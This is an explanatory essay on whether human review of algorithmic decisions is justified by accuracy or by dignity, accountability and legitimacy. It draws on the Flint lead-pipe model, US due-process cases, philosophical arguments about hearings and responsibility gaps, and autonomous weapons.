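# Accuracy versus dignity, accountability and legitimacy as reasons to keep humans in decisions

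## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments, hospitals, lenders and employers use formulas and AI systems to help decide who gets bail, who keeps a benefit, which scans show disease and who loses a job. On some of these tasks, the system makes fewer mistakes than people do. People disagree about whether a person should still decide such cases, or at least review them. Defenders of human involvement argue that institutions owe the people they make decisions about a hearing, a way to contest the result and someone accountable for the decision. Critics reply that requiring people to review a more accurate system causes more wrong decisions, and that whoever writes the rule can know this in advance.

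In the strict sense, a decision about a person is automated when a formula or AI system determines the outcome and no person judges the case. Many of the systems in dispute only recommend or rank, and an official makes the final decision. The best-known example of a public body giving up an accurate tool involved one of these advisory systems.

### Flint's water pipes

In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from the Flint River without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes leached into the tap water. Much of it came from the service lines, which connect each building to the water main. Nobody knew which lines were lead. The city's records were old maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, and they were often wrong. *ActiveRemediation* (2018) describes a machine-learning model that used property data, water tests and these records to estimate the probability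 that each home had a hazardous line. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues updated it as crews dug. The paper reports a true positive rate of 97%, meaning that the model classed 97% of the hazardous lines as hazardous. It also reports a ranking score of nearly 0.92, meaning that the model gives a randomly chosen hazardous line a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time.

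Through 2017, crews in Flint inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%, according to Alexis Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019). Then the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and set the model's predictions aside. By mid-December 2018, its contractors had explored 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15%. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) gives the contractors' rates as $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that turns up a safe pipe. Including the digs that turn up safe pipes, the city therefore pays about $6,300 for each lead line it removes at a 70% hit rate, and $22,000 at 15%.

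In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq cites Flint as a city that returned to human decision-making under community pressure. That is roughly right, but people chose a policy of even coverage rather than having experts judge each house in the model's place. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to dig in every ward, and at every house on a chosen block, because residents complained that crews had done a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said that residents would not trust a computer model.

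Spreading digs evenly across areas lowers the hit rate by itself, and the 2017 crews had worked in the areas with the most lead. A fairer check on the model compares its earlier predictions with what crews found in 2018. Webb and colleagues made this comparison. They built the model, so they are not neutral, but the excavation data are public. In the precinct where crews dug most, the model had predicted lead at 14% of homes, and crews found almost no lead in 417 digs. In a precinct where it had predicted lead at 84% of homes, crews dug only 58 times and found lead every time.

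The community was also divided. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit that brought the model back included a local group, Concerned Pastors for Social Action; a Flint resident, Melissa Mays; and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Under the terms in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city had to work through as many as 5,200 of the most likely addresses before digging elsewhere, with limited exceptions. Hit rates recovered to nearly their old level. The city went on to check the rest as well. When it finished at the end of July 2026, crews had excavated about 31,930 addresses and found copper at 18,950 of them, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026). In hindsight, the model's main contribution was to the order of the digging, which matters a great deal to a family drinking from a lead pipe.

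This story raises the question of which method makes fewer mistakes and the separate question of what the city owed its residents besides a correct guess about their pipes. The model clearly did better at finding lead quickly. Water Online (2019) quotes a resident, Arthur Woodson, who raised both issues at a council meeting. He said that the city should have been using the model and that residents had not once been able to speak to AECOM. The two complaints are compatible, and going back to the model addressed only the first.

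### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of cases that a method gets right. A method's errors are either false positives, where it reports something that is absent, or false negatives, where it misses something that is present. The comparative error rate is how often a system is wrong compared with people, or with people using the system, on the same cases.

Suppose a benefits agency screens 1,000 claims for ineligibility, and 200 of the claimants really are ineligible. These figures are invented:

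| Who decides | Eligible claimants refused (false positives) | Ineligible claimants paid (false negatives) | Errors per 1,000 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 90% |
| System alone | 50 | 20 | 70 | 93% |
| System, with an official reviewing every case | 45 | 40 | 85 | 91.5% |

The system alone is more accurate than the officials alone. The officials make fewer wrong decisions with its help, but requiring them to review its decisions results in 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than using the system alone. Critics of mandatory review have this pattern in mind, but whether real reviewers produce it is an empirical question.

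The table also shows that "fewer errors" can be misleading. The system refuses more eligible people than the officials do, but offsets this by catching more ineligible ones. If refusing an eligible person is exactly four times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the errors in the three rows are equally bad overall. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer the officials, even without considering dignity or hearings. So anyone claiming that a system is more accurate than people needs to compare them on the same cases and decide which errors matter more.

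Flint's hit rate falls short on both counts. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from different houses, and a hit rate covers only the homes where crews dug. It leaves out false negatives, the lead lines under homes that crews skipped, which residents whose yards hadn't been dug up had reason to worry about.

### Better results and better treatment

A process value is something good about how someone makes a decision, whether or not it makes the outcome more accurate. Other reasons for involving a person are predictions that the person will notice something and the decision will be better for it. People can demand human involvement for either kind of reason, and they often don't say which they mean.

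Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance because it flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when someone made the effort to look into it. If claimants should get a hearing because it can catch such mistakes, the reason for the hearing is accuracy. That reason weakens as the data get better, and it disappears if a cheaper check catches the same mistakes.

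Suppose an official holds a hearing, listens to the claimant, gives reasons, and reaches the same decision a formula would have reached. Whether someone believes in a process value depends on whether they think the claimant still received something the agency owed her. The test is artificial, because nobody could know beforehand that a hearing would change nothing, but it separates process values from accuracy as reasons to keep a human in the decision.

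A further argument falls between them. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links the chance to be heard with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards. That would be a benefit of hearings even if they never corrected an error. But it is still a prediction about consequences, and Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence for it.

Someone's reason for keeping a human in a decision affects what would persuade them to remove the human. If they predict that a human will produce better outcomes, a machine that performs better can prove them wrong. Better performance can't refute a process value such as dignity, though it can mean that more people are harmed by errors when a human is kept for that reason.

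### Dignity, accountability, contestability, legitimacy

Dignity is a person's standing as someone to reason with and recognise, not merely to sort. Theories of dignity differ widely. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings of the term in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. He also points out that a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee dignity, since an official who judges a stranger in a few minutes, in public, may humiliate her more than a form would.

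An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can judge it and impose consequences. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, warn that software tends to scatter accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. But under institutional accountability, an organisation can answer for a system through approval, audit, liability and appeal, without having a person decide each case. Flint had some of this in 2019, when a model ranked the addresses and the settlement required the city to report every month on its progress and spending.

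Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it in light of reasons. Voice is only the chance to tell the decision-maker one's side. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a loan applicant whose credit file contains a mistake. She can tell a loan officer about it, but an automated application may have no place to report it. In that case she has no voice, and she cannot contest a refusal unless the lender has an appeals process.

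Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decider has that right, and either can exist without the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the question of legitimacy comes before questions about how a system treats different groups, because improving an illegitimate system may only help to keep it in place. They use the word in both senses. They ask whether using a system is morally justifiable, but they also argue that institutions need legitimacy because people will otherwise resist them, which is a point about belief. Wong's remark that Flint's residents would not trust a computer model was also about belief. Such distrust was a practical problem for the city, but it did not settle whether the city had the right to rely on the model.

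### What the person does, and when

Human review means that a person with the power to change the result examines an individual case, before or after the system's output takes effect. Review is mandatory when a rule requires it for every case of a certain type, whether or not anyone asks for it. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the system's recommendation.

People can take part in decisions in several ways, which can usefully be distinguished by what happens if the person does nothing. A judge who reads a risk score and then sets bail is making the decision, and without her there is none. An official who must sign off on a system's proposed refusal is approving it, and the refusal doesn't take effect until he signs. When a supervisor watches a stream of automated refusals, they go out unless she steps in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call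 the first two arrangements a gate and the third a switch. On an older scale of automation, the move from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" is one more step, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the person's role in kind.

Under their definition, an official who signs everything without reading it still counts as a gate, because no refusal takes effect without the signature. They state that the right position in the chain is not enough for a gate to be useful, and that the person also needs the information, ability and authority to make use of it.

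A supervisor may watch a system in real time, review its logs every week, or set limits before it runs. Only watching in real time can stop a particular wrong decision before it takes effect; a weekly review improves later decisions. An appeal also comes after the decision, but it reopens that one decision, and the person affected usually starts it. This difference matters for the main dispute because someone can object to reviewing every case without objecting to reviewing the cases that people complain about.

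Huq shows that a right to a decision with a human in it would exclude nothing, because people already choose every system's architecture, collect and label the data it learns from, tune it and maintain it. To have content, the demand must be for a person's judgement after the machine has classified someone. Huq asks why that moment should matter so much, and ends up rejecting a general right to a human decision. An obvious reply is that the engineers, who never met the claimant, could allow for people like her but could not listen to her, and that she had no decision to object to until the system produced one.

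### The two positions

Defenders of keeping a person in decisions argue that an agency with the power to detain someone or cut off her income should be able to give her reasons and hear hers, and that someone there should have to answer for mistakes in her case. A low error rate doesn't help a person whose case was decided wrongly unless she has somewhere to take her complaint. Defenders also object to the usual comparison between a machine and a lone, biased human mind. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that machine learning mostly replaces bureaucracies, which surrounded their officials with rules, records and opportunities for correction because individual officials were unreliable. If an agency replaces a caseworker with software and drops those protections, it loses something that error rates don't measure. On this view, some loss of accuracy can be worth accepting, much as courts accept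 slower trials to make them fairer.

Critics of required human review start with the people harmed by the extra errors. If a system errs less than people do, and reviewers make its decisions worse, then requiring review means that some people will be detained or refused when the system would have treated them correctly. These people can't be identified in advance, but they have dignity just as the claimant who wants a hearing does. In Flint, they were the households with lead lines that waited while crews dug up copper elsewhere. Route Fifty reported that between January and August 2018, contractors dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at 163 and found it at 156. Critics add that human judgement is opaque too, and that people can honestly give reasons for a decision that aren't what produced it. They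 would rather put the effort into improving the system and making the institution answerable for it.

Each position combines claims about facts with claims about what people owe each other, and no single kind of evidence can support all of them. Studies that compare experts with formulas on the same cases help show whether the system makes fewer errors. Learning what happens when a person reviews the system's output takes experiments with reviewers and records of real overrides. Experiments can show that people accept a bad result more readily after a hearing, and surveys can show how much accuracy people say they would give up for one, but both measure whether people see a decision as legitimate, not whether it is. A case report can establish that a system failed and that nobody answered for it, but not how often that happens. Statutes record what legislators decided to require, but the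 legislators may have been mistaken. The premise that an agency owes a claimant a hearing even when the hearing won't change the decision is a moral one, and it needs an argument.

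## Philosophical and legal argument: dignity and the right to be heard

People who appeal to dignity or due process usually want both a hearing and a human decider, but an agency can provide one without the other. An official who settles a claim from a file, without contacting the claimant, is a human decider who holds no hearing. Software that processes a claimant's objections and recalculates gives her a chance to change the result, though no person has listened to her. Few arguments from dignity and due process support both demands equally well.

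### The right to a hearing in American law

The US Constitution bars government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure that let officials stop their aid after sending a letter and allowing a written objection, with a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible family may have nothing to live on while it waits. It required that recipients be allowed to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. It also required an impartial official to decide on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

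The Court reasoned that the state may not take away someone's means of living without a fair chance to answer its case. Many recipients cannot argue well in writing, it said, and a paper file is a poor basis for judging who is telling the truth. It concluded that the state must hear recipients in person before stopping their payments. Justice Brennan mentioned a national commitment to dignity in his opinion, but most of his reasons for an oral hearing were about getting the facts right. Justice Black warned in dissent that if agencies find it hard to remove people from the rolls, they will be slower to add them.

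Six years later George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, asked for the same right and lost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court left him a hearing after the cut-off but not before it. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful deprivation together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court wrote no equation, but as a formula the test requires an extra safeguard when

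(p₀ − p₁) × V > C

Here p₀ is the risk of a wrongful deprivation under the existing procedure, p₁ is the risk with the safeguard added, V is the weight of what the person stands to lose, and C is the burden on the government. The parties disputed even p₀. Their figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

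Suppose the invented benefits agency from the opening section is stopping existing payments. Reviewing every case spared five eligible people per 1,000 from a wrong decision. A court applying the test would weigh that benefit against the reviewers' wages and the 20 extra payments to ineligible people. If review spared nobody, p₀ − p₁ would be zero or negative, and the test could not require review even if it were free.

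Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected to this the same year. In a passage that Huq quotes, he wrote that the Court saw accuracy as the "sole purpose of procedural protections". In 1981 he looked for a dignitary theory of due process to put beside it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A procedure affects the people who go through it, whatever the result.
2. People need to explain and justify their actions, and losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth.
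3. A state that respects its citizens has to take such effects into account.
4. So the state may owe someone a hearing that makes its decisions no more accurate.

Huq replies that existing law gives little weight to participation for its own sake. The closest example he finds is the criminal defendant's right to choose a lawyer or represent himself. But most defendants have a lawyer speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that distance them from the judge. Huq concludes that the law protects the choice of an agent rather than personal involvement. This inference seems hasty, since a defendant whose lawyer puts his case to the court has still had his side heard. Huq also admits that legal practice is only a rough guide to morality, and that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on a citizen depends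 on her taking part as an equal.

If Mashaw is right, the state owes people a hearing. He wrote when only people could conduct one, so his premises don't settle whether explaining oneself to a machine would satisfy the need he describes.

### Giving an account of oneself

In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts applying a legal norm to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Unlike the animal or the house, a person has her own view of the matter, and the law already relies on her to understand its rules and apply them to her own conduct. Applying a rule to her without letting her explain herself treats her as if she were the house. Whoever applies the law must therefore hear her account and pay attention to it.

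This gives dignity a definite meaning. It also explains why a hearing matters even when the claimant is going to lose, since she is owed attention to her account, not a particular verdict. Huq considers another of Waldron's ideas, that dignity is a high rank everyone now shares, and finds it of little obvious use for thinking about algorithms. The point about explaining oneself, however, applies to them directly.

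A scoring formula with a fixed list of inputs fails Waldron's test because it has no place for a claimant's explanation. A language model that reads a claimant's letter and answers its points is a harder case, because what she wrote can change the result. Whether the model pays attention to her point of view or only produces text that fits her letter depends on what understanding is, and Waldron's argument doesn't settle that. His argument rules out decisions that the people affected can't respond to. To rule out a machine as the listener, it would also need the premise that only a person can understand an explanation.

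### Someone to bear the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), supplies a premise of this kind. She borrows the idea of recognition respect from Stephen Darwall, meaning the respect that people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Her argument concerns decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, which come with the role.
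2. When the decision will shape someone's life, respect for her requires that a person endorse it for her case, aware of what it will mean for her, and take responsibility for it.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. So a human should make the decision and communicate it, even if the system would have reached the same one.

Her complaint is separate from the worry about responsibility gaps, because she thinks that something is missing even when the decision is correct.

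Susienka doubts that a human signature would fix the problem. Officials who can override a system face pressure to go along with it, and she cites Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 Council of Europe study, that such people end up as "moral crumple zones" who absorb the blame for something they only partly control. Her argument therefore demands more than a signature. A judge who really takes responsibility for a sentence has to be free to reject the system's advice, and will sometimes reject good advice. Susienka doesn't say how many extra errors recognition would be worth. She leaves the question of which cases deserve protection to public deliberation, and allows that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall.

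She also concedes that people whom courts have treated with bias might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't necessarily stop them from having one. If the person concerned can waive recognition, the argument supports a right to ask for a human decider, but not mandatory review of every case.

A second part of her argument applies even when a defendant chooses to have a machine decide the case. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people who hand over their judgements lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society, which degrades the decision-makers themselves. But this is largely a prediction about how officials and citizens will change, and she offers little evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

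### Can a human decider make things worse?

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among the supporters of such a right. His objections are directly relevant to her argument.

He complains that dignity is too vague to decide anything until someone ties it to a fuller moral theory, and he repeats Schopenhauer's jibe that it is the "shibboleth" of moralists who have no real basis for their morals. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the word without explaining it, but it has less force against Waldron and Susienka, who both say what respect consists of and what would violate it.

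Huq's stronger objection is that a hurried public hearing can humiliate someone. The official may also dislike the person, for bad reasons or for none, whereas a machine has no animus and passes no personal judgement. Huq therefore suggests that many people would keep more of their dignity by staying out of human sight. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm.

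This shows that a human decider is not enough for dignity, but one may still be necessary. Susienka could agree that a contemptuous judge fails to give recognition and still deny that a machine gives any. Huq's suggestion is also as much an empirical guess as the assumption he criticises. Someone applying for a benefit because of an embarrassing illness may well prefer to fill in a form, while someone accused of fraud may badly want to face her accuser. A hearing that people can request but don't have to attend would suit both.

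Huq also suspects that the wish for a human to decide may not last. Practices that seem dehumanising to people today may seem sensible and mundane to their children, which would make the demand for human review little more than an aesthetic preference. This would be a strong reply if the case for human deciders rested on how people feel. But a value can fade because people realised it was mistaken or because they forgot why it mattered, and we can't tell which from the fading alone. Susienka treats growing public support for AI decision-makers as a reason to ask what has gone wrong between people and their institutions.

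Huq's last point about participation concerns mercy. Someone may want a human to look at her case because she hopes for leniency, even though the decision was correct. He answers that nobody has a right to mercy because it is discretionary. That is true, but she could still claim a right to have her plea considered by someone able to grant mercy.

### Judges who could be judged

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect the argument that humans judge more accurately to weaken as machines improve. They defend human judgement on democratic grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that citizens of a democracy are equals who rule themselves. When one citizen judges another, the two remain equals only if their roles could be reversed, meaning that the judge lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. A machine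 can't go to prison or lose its income, so it can't judge citizens as one of them, however good its verdicts are. Their main example is the jury, whose members come from the public and return to it.

This argument requires a human decider but not a conversation. Jurors sit in silence, and a defendant may decline to testify. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson differ here from Waldron, whose argument depends on the exchange between the person and whoever applies the law.

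The difficulty is deciding how real the possibility of trading places has to be. A judge with a secure salary will probably never apply for food assistance or spend a night in jail because she can't afford bail. If it is enough that the law would apply to her in principle, reversibility is easy to satisfy and may add little to the defendant's standing. If trading places has to be a realistic possibility, many human judges fail the test, as machines do. Jurors pass more easily than professional judges or benefits officials, whose decisions are the ones in which agencies are most likely to use algorithms.

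A critic could also find reversibility in the legislators who adopt a bail algorithm and the voters who elect them, since any of them could be scored by it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the person who decides the individual case to be exposed to such decisions too, because they think this gives judging its humility. Someone who thinks of bail as mainly a prediction has little reason to accept this view of good judging.

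### Cases that don't fit the rule

The computer scientist Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), defends human discretion as a way of serving individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Statistical systems generalise from earlier cases, so if an agency owes a claimant individual justice, a person has to judge her case. Binns accepts that this can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as consistency between similar cases.

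Huq denies that the contrast is so sharp. Human judges generalise too, and an agency can feed a system detailed evidence about one individual. But he accepts part of the complaint, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, believes that it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees blue. Only the friend's evidence depends on what the screen was showing. Similarly, evidence that people like the defendant often cheat doesn't depend on whether this defendant cheated. Huq thinks that this matters when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past, because punishing people on such evidence won't deter them. He doesn't see this problem with predictions, which make up most official uses of machine learning and include those behind bail and parole decisions.

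Huq says that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. But a person punished because of how similar people behave can complain on her own behalf that nothing she did could have made a difference. This is an objection to statistical proof of guilt whether a human or a machine relies on it, so it is not a reason to prefer a human who reads the same statistics.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, keep the concern for the individual without requiring a human decider. They point out that accuracy is an average, so a rule that works well overall may work badly for the person it is about to harm. Suppose a bail tool gets 90% of its cases right but gives one defendant a 55% chance of missing her court date. A decision to jail her on that basis is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

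They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits, and should inflict serious harm only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. The care required depends on three things:

- **Harm.** The worse the consequence, the more certain the decision-maker has to be.
- **Individualisation.** The rule should take in enough relevant information about this person. Adding detail has a cost, because the more precisely a system describes a patient, the fewer past patients resemble her.
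- **Uncertainty.** More data can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty about things that are still open. No amount of information about a newborn could justify locking it up for life as a future murderer.

On this view, a decision can violate someone's right even when it is correct. A sentence chosen by coin toss wrongs the defendant even if it happens to be the right sentence, while an honest mistake made after due care does not violate the right. Cen and Raghavan think that dignity underlies the right but is too malleable to apply by itself. They explicitly allow an algorithm to make the final decision, provided that it takes uncertainty into account and the person can contest the result. An agency could therefore automate decisions and still honour the right by having the system refuse to decide doubtful cases.

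Cen and Raghavan argue that only data-driven rules should carry this burden, even though people apply crude rules too, because human errors vary. If one employer misjudges a job applicant, she can try another, but if every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, they will all make the same mistake. They add that a judge can take account of a fact nobody anticipated, whereas most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. This second point holds for risk scores but is weaker for newer systems that read free text.

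The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi go further in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), arguing that human and machine decisions about people differ in kind. Data about a person's life tends to record what she did but not why. Machines also don't feel emotions, which they, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, consider part of moral reasoning because emotions register what matters. And many decisions serve conflicting goals. A college may want consistent admissions, a varied class and an occasional exception for an unusual applicant, but have no fixed formula for combining these goals.

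They also question what accuracy means in such cases. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a right answer, but how long he should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. A forecast of reoffending can't settle how much weight reoffending should carry. The sentence itself also affects whether he reoffends, so the forecast isn't about a fixed fact.

Huq agrees with more of this than his conclusion suggests. He too thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and Solove and Matsumi quote him saying so. He disagrees with them about how many decisions have one. Huq treats bail as a prediction, but someone still has to make the value judgement of how much risk justifies jailing a person who hasn't been convicted. A legislature could make that judgement once by setting a threshold for all cases. Solove and Matsumi would rather keep room to depart from such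 a threshold when a case calls for it. They also see some merit in human inconsistency, because a bias applied with perfect consistency hits the same people every time. Their argument supports leaving certain decisions entirely to people, but it gives little support to adding a human reviewer to a machine's decisions, because they think human and machine judgement often combine badly.

### Decisions to kill

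Opponents of autonomous weapons make the dignity claim in its strongest form. Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argued that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called in 2013 for states to halt the development of such weapons, and in later articles made dignity central to his case. Their reasoning can be put this way:

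1. Nobody may take a human life without a decision-maker who appreciates what it means to end it.
2. A machine can't appreciate this, and treats the person as a target that fits a profile.
3. So no machine should decide to kill, even if it would kill fewer people by mistake than soldiers do.

Heyns added that someone facing a machine has no one to appeal to, and so loses even the hope that the other side will hold its fire.

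In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey favours limits on these weapons but advises against relying on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and ordinary weapons also violate dignity in many of those senses. She thinks there are stronger arguments about whether a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant and whether a human keeps meaningful control. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has argued that an autonomous weapon violates a victim's dignity no more than a bomb dropped by a pilot who never sees the victim.

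A German case that Huq cites also shows that dignity requires more than a responsible person making the decision. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. A government minister would have given the order, but the court still found that the law violated the passengers' dignity by treating them as objects.

Asaro and Heyns can reply that a human decider is necessary but not sufficient. A pilot can refuse an order, and some do. That reply depends on valuing the chance of refusal even when it is small and even when a machine would have spared more civilians. Huq gives a different reason for keeping people involved: fully automated drones would make killing cheaper and so more frequent. He thinks one might speak of an obligation to keep a human role if it reduced the use of these drones without seriously harming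 a war effort. His argument rests on a prediction about consequences and does not depend on whether machine killing is an indignity.

Neither side is asking for a hearing, since a soldier doesn't hold one before firing and nobody can hold one afterwards. By contrast, a court can release a defendant jailed because of a bad score, and an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped. According to the dissent in Eldridge's case, though, his family had lost its home and furniture by then.

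## Philosophical and legal argument: responsibility, contestation and legitimate authority

The Mathews in *Mathews v. Eldridge* was the cabinet secretary in charge of disability benefits. He took office in 1975, three years after the government stopped Eldridge's payments, so he had played no part in the decision he defended in court. Government officials often answer for decisions that other people made, so perhaps someone can also answer for a decision that no person made.

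### Answering for a refused benefit

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. Bovens also requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, or imposed by another body. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still be good at getting people redress.

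Suppose a clerk refuses a woman housing benefit because her savings are over the limit, and she appeals to a tribunal. The clerk and his agency are the actor, and the tribunal is the forum. The clerk explains that he counted a savings account in her name. The tribunal asks whether he knew the money belonged to her mother, and he admits that he missed a note about it on her form. The tribunal judges the refusal wrong. The agency has to pay the arrears, and the clerk's manager speaks to him about reading the forms.

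Suppose a model trained on past claims classes her as ineligible, and the agency's software sends out the refusal. Bovens allows organisations to be actors, so the agency can take the clerk's place. The model can't be the actor, because it has no duty to explain itself and no consequence would matter to it. The agency can explain why it bought the model and how often the model is wrong. When the tribunal asks whether the model counted the mother's money as the claimant's, the agency may be unable to say. The tribunal can still look at the bank statements, reverse the refusal and order the agency to pay. The agency may then improve the model or decide that losing a few appeals would cost less.

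Most of the accountability relationship Bovens describes therefore works without a human decider. The weak point is explaining this particular refusal, and the agency's ability to do that depends more on the type of model than on automation itself. With a simple points formula, the agency could show the tribunal every step of the decision, which the clerk could not do for his own thinking.

Bovens doesn't count transparency as accountability, because an agency can publish information without any particular forum examining it. He also excludes consultation, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. A hearing before a decision therefore gives the claimant a voice but doesn't yet hold anyone accountable.

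It was hard to find the right person to blame in a large organisation long before AI. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it can get hold of, or each official in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the proportionate approach is morally the most adequate. A model makes this approach the hardest of the four to follow, because the people who shaped the refusal of a claim include programmers and data analysts who never saw that claim.

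### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

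A machine that keeps learning in use no longer fits any such description. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust.

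A benefits model can differ from the lift, because an agency can train it, stop it learning and test it on old claims. The tests show roughly how many eligible people the model will refuse, though not which ones. Matthias denies that such statistics settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But the system in the opening section's invented table refuses 50 eligible people in every 1,000 claims, and a director who adopts it knowing this can't plausibly say that wrong refusals were unforeseeable.

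Matthias also considers having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If every program came with its own expert, he writes, nobody would need the program. This objection is weaker for a benefits agency, which already employs people who can assess claims. But if they assessed every claim as thoroughly as before, the agency would save no work, so it has a reason to let them do less.

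Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described one problem out of at least four, and that systems which don't learn can cause them too. Their gaps apply to the refused benefit as follows:

| Gap | What is missing | In the refused claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The programmer, the analyst and the manager each have a good excuse |
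| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The clerk who passes on the refusal can't tell the claimant why |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to a public forum | The agency can't tell the tribunal how the model reached its result |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The supplier's engineers think that wrong refusals are the agency's problem |

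The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A no-fault compensation scheme would pay this claimant without explaining anything to her. Appointing a reviewer would make it someone's job to look for mistakes, which helps with active responsibility, but a reviewer can't explain a model they don't understand.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace much of the public accountability gap to a change in who exercises discretion. Caseworkers who met claimants used to have a good deal of it, but as agencies automate, it moves to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who choose the data. Many of them work for private contractors, who don't answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Agencies also share data, so a citizen may struggle to find out who introduced a mistake. Adding a reviewer at the end of this process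 doesn't give that reviewer the discretion caseworkers once had.

### Blaming the nearest person

The phrase "moral crumple zone", which Susienka takes from Yeung, comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). It refers to a person who takes the blame for an automated system and so protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

Elish's examples include an Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the usual protections against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle of the wings then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading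 became valid again and the warning came back.

American news reports focused on the pilots, who had made serious mistakes, but Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish adds that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot can be at fault when a crash results from the way the pilot and autopilot interact.

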